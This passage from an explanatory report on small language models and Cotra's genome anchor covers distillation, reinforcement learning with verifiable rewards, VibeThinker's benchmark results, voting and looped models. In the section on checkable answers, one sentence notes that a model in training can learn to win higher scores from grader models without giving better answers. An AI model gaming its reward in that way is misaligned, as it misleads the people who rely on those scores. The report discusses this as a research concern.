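A small model that has already trained on thousands of tokens per parameter gains little from additional ordinary text, but it can still gain a great deal from a larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have built small models this way. The students' scores are therefore better evidence that capable small models can exist than that training can produce them without a teacher.

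### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, the target for each prediction is the single token that came next. The most direct form of distillation replaces it with the teacher's probabilities for every token that could have come next. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ for every token.

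Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the text so far is "She drank a cup of", and the next token in the training text is "tea".

| Token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p/q) | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.109 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.122 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| sand | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The loss is the sum of the fourth column, 0.121. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes the score behind the student's probability for that token, calculated as the target minus q. Ordinary training makes "coffee" less likely because it isn't the word that came next. Training on the teacher's probabilities makes it more likely, so a single sentence teaches the student that people also drink coffee.

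*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists this extra information about the alternatives as one possible explanation of why distillation works. Others are that distillation reduces noise in training or discourages overfitting, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. The paper names Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM as model families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary training, but it also cites a study that found the opposite.

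Training a small model with a larger teacher does not guarantee strong performance. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba tested several small models before any chat training. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which learned from a teacher, scored 26.3% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.8%. The two models also trained on different text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

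### Training on text the teacher wrote

To match probabilities, developers need access to the teacher's internal calculations, and the two models usually have to share a vocabulary. Developers who can get only text from the teacher train the student to predict that text, just as they would with text written by people. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned partly from textbook-style lessons written by larger models. Such text can be clearer than most websites, but it may also contain reworded test questions, as described earlier.

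The teacher's text can include its reasoning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to produce 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The AIME 2025 scores below, and all of GPT-4o's scores, come from Alibaba's tests.

| Model | Parameters, billions | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % | GPQA-Diamond, % |
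|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 22.8 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5 | – | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 50.4 | 27.8 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | unknown | 11.1 | 7.6 | 46.0 |

The AIME 2025 scores are more reliable because that contest took place after DeepSeek released the students. The Llama student's score fell by almost half between the two contests, while the teacher's fell by only an eighth. Each contest has only 30 problems, so some of that difference could be chance. Even on the newer problems, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored three times as high as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, so its score understates what its weights could do with one.

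### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. After one wrong step, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate its own text and the teacher grade it.

For each token the student wrote, the teacher calculates its own probability for that token, and the grade is ln(p/q). In the example above, "coffee" gets +0.41 and "sand" gets −1.10. The average grade over everything the student might write is −0.157, which is minus the KL divergence with p and q swapped. This swapped loss is large when the student often writes tokens that the teacher gives a low probability, whereas the original loss is large when the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens.

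Developers often use the two kinds of training in sequence. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) starts by training Qwen3-4B on 20,000 solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student then makes four attempts at each of 50,000 other problems, and the teacher's probabilities provide the feedback. The two stages can also have different teachers. *OfficeTown* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B with one model supplying the demonstrations and another grading the attempts. The second stage doesn't reward task completion, so the teacher's grades are the only feedback.

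Alibaba used this sequence for all the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers for the second stage were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. Alibaba reports that the sequence took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage training it gave its largest models.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on its own attempts, but an automatic check replaces the teacher. Alibaba compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, using only math and code problems. Both runs started from the same student, which had already trained on its teachers' text. LiveCodeBench tests models on programming contest problems. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

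| Further training | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % | LiveCodeBench, % | GPQA-Diamond, % | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores on every test with a tenth of the computing time. Leaked problems could have inflated the scores, but probably by about the same amount in both runs. One likely reason is that distillation provides more feedback. A check on the final answer gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, while a teacher grades every token.

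Alibaba also claims that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, lets the student solve problems that were previously out of its reach. The evidence for this is thin, because the gain on each of two tests was a single problem out of 30. The share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024, and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025.

DeepSeek made a similar comparison with larger models. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

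*Scale or Reason?* (2025) goes further and calls distillation "a necessary ingredient for strong performance at smaller scales". It cites DeepSeek's result, an average of 71.6 against 58.5 over four tests, and one from the French company Mistral. But Mistral's distilled model, with 24 billion parameters, averaged 60.7, and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.9. A gap of under two points suggests that a teacher helps, but not that one is necessary. Both results also come from models much larger than those of interest here.

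### Counting the teacher's cost

These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues included it in a study of students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. All the students learned by matching probabilities. By the usual rules of thumb, the total cost is

total FLOP = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

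N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's training text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student with 750 million parameters learns from a teacher with 7.75 billion, and each trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Training the student takes 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, running the teacher takes 2 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 7 × 10²¹, so the teacher accounts for 99% of the total.

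Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer has no teacher and wants only one small model, ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute. If a teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation can do better, but only up to an amount of student training that increases with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training matches distillation and then does better.

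A genome-sized model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter may well be past that point. Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with unlimited data, even the best teacher only gets a student to the same loss as ordinary training. A teacher can therefore greatly reduce the amount of text a small model needs, but it does not lower the minimum loss set by the model's size.

This result applies to predicting ordinary text. It may not hold for reasoning traces, because websites contain little text in which someone writes out thousands of words of trial and error before answering. For those traces, the teacher may supply something that more web text would not.

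### Teachers that are too strong

In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher lowered the student's loss up to a point, after which the loss rose again. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, the student became less able to imitate it, so the KL divergence between them grew.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A modest-sized teacher trained for a very long time can therefore also be too strong for its student. The best teacher for a small student is weaker than the best teacher for a large one. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

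Some researchers choose teachers close to the student's size. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B, and a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters to teach Gemma 4 E4B, which has 8 billion. Lower running costs alone could explain such choices. DeepSeek's smallest student still improved a great deal by learning from a teacher with over 400 times as many parameters, though a weaker teacher might have taught it even better.

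The capacity gap is mild evidence against the architecture reading of the genome anchor. If a model with a few billion parameters could do everything a much larger model can, a good enough training method should be able to teach it to. However, the training method may be the problem, since Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to limits on what the student can learn as well as on what it can represent.

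### What a teacher changes for the anchor

Cotra gave a practical reason to doubt that researchers could search a genome-sized space. Researchers can build an ordinary neural network while assuming very little about how intelligence works. If they cut its parameters a millionfold but kept its computation the same, they would have to design much more of it themselves, which she saw as a large step toward ordinary programming. They would need to understand how the genome specifies a brain, or invent something that works equally well.

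Distilled models are not evidence against this objection, because the student is usually an ordinary network, and Cotra never doubted that gradient training works on those. The student also learns from a model that was trained in a much larger parameter space. Similarly, Shuvaev and colleagues fitted their small "genomic" network to the weights of a large trained one.

Evolution had no larger genome to copy. It got one piece of feedback per lifetime, which didn't show which base pairs were responsible, while a student model gets feedback from its teacher on every token. In Cotra's formula, this cuts the student's horizon, H, to a fraction of a second, even for skills that the teacher could learn only from rewards that came much later. Training the teacher still takes the compute that the long horizon requires.

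If a small model can become transformative only by learning from a transformative teacher, it cannot be the first transformative model. The genome anchor's parameter count would then be right for later models, but one of the neural network hypotheses would better predict when the first one arrives.

The teacher makes much less difference to the comparison of total training compute. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion parameters for each token. If it trained on all of the family's 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 40 times what Qwen3-0.6B would have needed for the same text. But the anchor's median estimate of 3 × 10³³ FLOP is about 600 million times larger than the teacher's total. Even if algorithmic progress since 2020 has reduced that estimate by a factor of 700, as assumed earlier, it is still almost a million times larger.

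### Small models without a teacher

One reply to this objection is that developers use large models as teachers because they already have them, and that a small model might have learned the same things another way. The finding that ordinary training catches up with distillation, given enough text, supports this reply for general language ability.

Scores from before the teachers were used in Qwen3's final training also support it. At that stage, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 35.4% for Llama 3 8B, so Alibaba had matched a model nearly five times as large before using either kind of distillation described above. But Qwen3's training text may have included material written by larger models, as almost any recent collection of web text does.

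A teacher model can be smaller than its student. Alibaba trained its largest models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, on a small set of solutions, most of them written by QwQ-32B, an older model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then made Qwen3-235B-A22B a strong reasoner. Busbridge and colleagues also found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. In principle, then, each model in a chain of small models could improve on the last.

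The cleanest test in mathematics is Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero. DeepSeek started from a 7-billion-parameter model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first of the models that reason at length, so its training text could not have included such a model's reasoning. About 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's version) | 7.9 | 4.6 |
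| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (learned from R1) | 50.4 | 27.8 |

So a small model can develop much better reasoning without a reasoning model to copy. The distilled model is well ahead on AIME 2024, but its 10-point lead on the newer contest is within the margin of error for 30 problems. The comparison is rough because the two started from different models and Qwen2-Math specializes in mathematics. Qwen2-Math's developers may also have trained it on worked solutions by larger non-reasoning models.

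Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek got large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, size alone cannot explain these failures. The starting model's knowledge of mathematics probably matters too.

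The most successful small reasoning models have used teachers. In *VibeThinker-3B*, for instance, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their model on reasoning traces from stronger models before applying extensive reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that a teacher is helpful but not necessary for learning to predict text, while the best reasoning scores at a few billion parameters may still depend on one.

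In a wider sense, every language model has a larger teacher. Models are trained on text written by humans, whose brains each have at least ten thousand times as many synapses as a small model has parameters. Training a small model without an artificial teacher would therefore only partly reproduce the conditions of evolution, which also took place without human text.

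## Longer reasoning at answer time in mathematics and code

A small model taught by a reasoning model mainly learns to write out thousands of words of working before it answers. Developers can also train this behavior with reinforcement learning. In both cases the gain depends on test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer. A model can use it for a longer chain of thought, repeated attempts at the same problem, or a search in which a second program checks its work.

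### Chain of thought, voting and search

A plain network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if it has to answer a hard problem at once, it must fit the whole solution into that amount. A chain of thought removes this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result, read it back as input, and use it to work out the next one. To multiply 37 by 48, it can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and 37 × 2 is 74, then subtract. It can also abandon an approach that isn't working and start again.

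Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that answer length and accuracy rose together in a model with 7 billion parameters. When Nvidia raised the limit on answer length during training from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off, and raising the limit further had a similar effect. Training also changed the model's weights, so longer answers may not explain the whole gain.

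Much of the extra text is padding. In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) penalized a 1.5-billion-parameter model for every token according to how surprising a second language model found it. The model's chains of thought became about 24% shorter, and its average accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Althoubi cites an experiment in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point lowered their accuracy.

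In voting, the model attempts a problem several times and a program picks the most common final answer. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and makes eight attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the vote is right about 90% of the time. If they are all the same, the vote is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

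A verifier is a program that judges answers. With a perfect one, such as a complete set of tests for a piece of code, a single correct attempt is enough. If the model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a verifier that makes no mistakes will find a correct answer among 32 attempts 81% of the time, even if some wrong answer is far more common than the right one. A verifier that can rate unfinished work can also guide a search. The model generates several possible next steps, and the search program keeps those with the highest ratings and continues from there. For mathematics written in ordinary language, the verifier is usually another neural network. Its mistakes limit the gain, because a longer search also produces more wrong solutions that the verifier rates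 as correct.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts the checking into training, so that the model needs fewer attempts later. A common version, group relative policy optimization, works like this:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, choosing its tokens partly at random. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails.
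2. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
3. It adjusts the weights to make every token in the attempts with positive advantages more likely, and every token in the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too fast.
4. The updated model attempts the next problems.

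If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore works best on problems the model solves only some of the time. It also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it rewards a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the key idea.

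In Cotra's formula, one such attempt is one data point. At a reading speed of three or four words a second, an attempt of 40,000 tokens lasts two to three subjective hours. That is far longer than the horizon for predicting the next word, but the genome anchor assumes a horizon of five years, which is nearly 20,000 times longer still. The overall recipe resembles the data reading of the anchor, in which a model learns mostly from immediate feedback and needs long-horizon data for only a small part of its training, but nothing in the recipe connects the size of that part to the genome.

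### VibeThinker-1.5B

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo has taken this kind of training furthest in very small models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2025) introduced the company's VibeThinker-1.5B, built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Xu and colleagues first trained the model on written-out solutions. For each of algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, they then chose the saved copy that solved the most problems at least once in several attempts, and averaged the weights of the four copies. They used this measure, rather than the more common one of success on the first attempt, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes produces. Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics and then on code, with extra emphasis on problems that the model solved about half the time.

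| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (starting model), % | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, % | VibeThinker-1.5B, % | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 28.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 22.7 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 55.9 | 65.9 |

HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The 2025 AIME and HMMT contests took place after Alibaba released the starting model, so its training data cannot have included their problems. Weibo's later training data could still contain reworded versions of the problems, although Xu and colleagues deleted samples that overlapped with the tests.

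Training took about 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $7,800 to rent at $2 an hour. The equivalent stage for DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000 on the same basis. Neither figure includes the cost of training the starting model, and Weibo's also excludes the cost of training any larger model that wrote the solutions.

The table shows why a small model's failures are weak evidence of what models of that size can do. In January 2025, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model was a good guide to what training could achieve at that size, and it solved fewer than a quarter of the AIME 2025 problems. Ten months later, another model of the same size solved three quarters. At 4 bits per parameter, 1.5 billion parameters would take up as much space as the genome, though these scores were measured without rounding the parameters to 4 bits.

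### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026 Xu and colleagues doubled the size and rebuilt the training process around Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, another Alibaba model.

They started with problems that had trustworthy answers or unit tests and used language models to write variations on them. Strong teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the most common answer was treated as correct. They trained the small model for five passes over the whole collection, then two more over a hard subset. The subset contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

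Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on mathematics, code and science, in that order. They had started the smaller model with a short limit on answer length and gradually raised it, but a short limit did lasting damage to this model by cutting off good solutions, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start. A further round of training in mathematics gave shorter correct answers a higher reward. If two correct attempts took 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, for example, the shorter would earn 1.2 and the longer 0.8. Wrong attempts still earned nothing, so the training did not reward giving up early.

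The three rounds of subject training produced three versions of the model. Xu and colleagues trained a single model on correct solutions from all three, giving priority to solutions to which it assigned fairly low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions about format and content.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B, % | With claim-level voting, % | Qwen3.5-4B, % | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion), % | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion), % |
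|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | – | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | – | 23.5 | 48.4 | 54.7 |

IMO-AnswerBench, with 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, is the most informative mathematics test here. With that many problems, the standard error of VibeThinker-3B's score is about two points, compared with four on AIME. The model clearly beats Qwen3.5-4B on this test and roughly equals DeepSeek V3.2, which has over 200 times as many parameters. On OJBench, a harder programming test, it scores 10 points below DeepSeek V3.2 and 16 below Kimi K2.5.

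All the tests in the table were public before the model came out. To check it on newer problems, Xu and colleagues used eight LeetCode programming contests from 25 April to 31 May 2026. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of its 128 submissions passed (96.1%), a score between those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* says that training had finished before these contests, but wrongly reports that the model solved 123 of 128 problems.

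This is good evidence that the model can program, but poor evidence of how it ranks against other models. Eight of the 14 models in the comparison passed more than 90% of their submissions. In one contest, VibeThinker-3B and seven others passed exactly 12 of 16, which suggests that they all failed the same hard problem. With only 32 problems, a gap of a few points is too small to rank the models.

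No independent test of these scores seems to have appeared. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the rival models' scores come from their own developers and from public leaderboards, so the models were not all tested under the same conditions. The best outside support comes from MiniCPM5-2B, which a different group built on a different base model. Its developer reports that it scores 86.5% on the same AIME problems with even fewer parameters. High scores in competition mathematics at this size are therefore probably not specific to Weibo's methods, though both figures could be somewhat inflated.

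### Voting on claims, and errors that agree

The voting column in the table comes from a method that Xu and colleagues call claim-level reliability assessment. The model attempts each problem 32 times. From each attempt it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends, then tries to refute each claim and marks it true or false. The weight of the attempt's vote is

(share of claims that pass)^5

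An attempt whose five claims all pass has a weight of 1. One failure reduces the weight to 0.33 and two reduce it to 0.08, so one attempt with no failures outweighs three with one failure each. The final answer is the one with the largest total weight. Checking five short claims takes much less work than rereading a whole solution.

The method adds between three and six points on the mathematics tests. But Xu and colleagues compare it with single attempts, not with an ordinary vote over the same 32 attempts, so checking the claims may contribute little. Althoubi gives some reason to suspect this. He weighted votes by various measures of a model's confidence, and none of the 280 combinations of method, test and model reliably beat an ordinary vote. The weighted and ordinary votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. He used eight attempts rather than 32 and did not test claim-by-claim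 checking, which might do better.

Voting can also select a wrong answer if a model repeats it often enough, and reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. He gave models with 8 and 32 billion parameters five sets of problems and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 14% to 26% on AIME problems and from 38% to 51% on MATH-500.

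That did not make voting less useful overall, because the models were also wrong less often when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, with or without reasoning. On problems that a model mostly got wrong, voting found the right answer 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that reasons better leaves fewer errors for voting to fix, and the remaining errors are harder to detect from disagreement among its attempts.

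### The computation behind an answer

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 3 billion parameters uses

2 × (3 × 10⁹) × 40,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

to write an answer of 40,000 tokens. The table below compares this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token. The token counts are assumptions rather than measured averages. Weibo capped VibeThinker-1.5B's answers at 40,000 tokens, so many of them must have been shorter.

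| Model and way of answering | Tokens | FLOP | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, brief answer | 1,000 | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 24.7 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 74.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 40,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning version | 40,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 92.3 |
| VibeThinker-3B, 32 attempts | 1,280,000 | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ | 96.7 |

The rule leaves out the compute used to refer back to earlier text, which could roughly double the total for a 40,000-token answer from a model of VibeThinker-3B's size. The last row also leaves out the compute used to check claims.

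When the small model reasons at length, it uses about five times as much computation as a large model that answers briefly, and it scores far higher. A large model that also reasons at length scores about the same as the small one but uses seven times as much computation. Their scores may be similar partly because the test is too easy to separate them.

The comparison is encouraging for the genome anchor, because the architecture reading needs computation to make up for a shortage of parameters, and in competition mathematics it evidently can. But the amounts are still tiny by the anchor's standards, since all 32 attempts together use less computation than the anchor's model would use in a second. The early plateaus in answer length suggest that writing more text will not be enough to close that gap.

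### Added ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, while a high pass@256 means that it can find the solutions if given many attempts.

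One study compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. Nearly all the problems a trained model could solve were ones the original could already solve.

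Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models had solved problems by guessing. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the original model had solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K and five of six in AIME 2024. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every unit test.

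By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. If Yue and colleagues are right, VibeThinker's abilities came mainly from its starting models and teachers, and reinforcement learning made those abilities dependable. Weibo assumes something similar in its training method, which first collects as many kinds of solution as possible and then strengthens the ones that work.

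Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), an Nvidia project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve some problems that its starting model had failed in every attempt. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* lists its score on AIME 2024 as 48.1%, compared with 28.5% for the distilled DeepSeek model it started from. That gain is in pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so it is consistent with both conclusions.

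*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Training for too long on problems a model can already solve makes its answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 even if the model has learned to solve other problems. Among the problems that the original model failed in every attempt, some became solvable during training. Luck could account for part of this. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts, without any training.

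In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. The trained model's pass@256 on two whole sets of problems was higher than the original model's. So the decline that Yue and colleagues found seems to depend partly on which problems developers train on.

Other work suggests that the changes are small but not trivial. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), replacing a small fraction of the original model's token choices kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The patched model also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained one did. But a method that only made the original model favour its most likely answers did not consistently produce the same gain on AIME, so the training does more than that. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what a model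 wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

The dispute over whether training adds new abilities is partly about words. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in three. One could say that training added nothing, since the original model could already do every step, but in practice nobody would have seen that model solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that improving the simple parts of a task does create new abilities. This seems the more useful way to speak, because what matters in practice is whether a solution is common enough for someone to find it.

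Under either view, the trained model has the ability, and it fits into a few billion parameters. The dispute therefore affects whether training can find good settings of a small model, not whether they exist. If reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already produces now and then, those solutions must first come from another source, which so far has been human text or a larger model. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives more reason for hope, concluding that large-scale reinforcement learning is what takes a model beyond its teacher.

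### Why the gains depend on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones to assign rewards, and search needs one to choose between steps. Voting doesn't need a verifier, but a program must be able to tell which answers match. This is easy for AIME problems, whose answers are numbers, but harder for legal opinions, which can agree in substance without sharing a sentence.

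These tests cover only part of mathematics. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that many common tests do not ask for proofs. A model can reach the right number through a bad argument, and training that checks only the number will reward that argument. For open-ended requests, Xu and colleagues had to replace the automatic check with other models that scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness, and a model in training can learn to get higher scores from them without giving better answers.

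VibeThinker scores close to the largest models in mathematics and most programming but well behind them on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning takes far fewer parameters than knowledge does. An alternative explanation is that developers have trained small models most heavily on mathematics and code because answers there are easiest to check automatically.

Cotra's virtual worker would have to do many jobs, such as managing people or choosing which product to develop, where feedback may take months. VibeThinker shows that a few billion parameters are enough for hard reasoning when feedback is quick and reliable. It is much weaker evidence about how many parameters, or how much experience, a model would need for work without such feedback.

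## Models that use each parameter many times

The genome anchor's model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each timestep, compared with about 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a model, partly because nobody had built one. She argued that researchers would already be using such a high ratio to reduce training computation if it gave impressive results in language, games or image recognition while needing only a few data points per parameter.

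Looped models, which pass their data through the same layers several times, are the closest attempt at such a design. The idea was already known in 2020, and *Loop-μP* (2026) traces it to Universal Transformers and ALBERT. But the first looped language models with billions of parameters appeared only in 2025.

### How a looped model works

A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer adjusts in turn. In a plain model, the state goes through each layer once, while a looped model sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, with the same weights.

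*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two layers that take in the text, four that repeat, and two that turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The repeated block also receives the original text on every pass, so that information about the input isn't lost. With 32 passes, the state goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model has weights for only eight.

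Some models always make the same number of passes, and others stop early on easy tokens. Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after each pass with those from the pass before, and stopped the model once the KL divergence between them fell below 0.0005. Stopping early barely changed the model's score on a test of conversation (5.56 instead of 5.63).

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) have an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each pass the probability that the model should stop there. The model stops when the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes, the cumulative values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.8 the model stops after the third pass.

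### Computation per parameter

Each pass costs as much as running the same number of separate layers:

FLOP per token = 2 × (parameters outside the loop + passes × parameters inside it)

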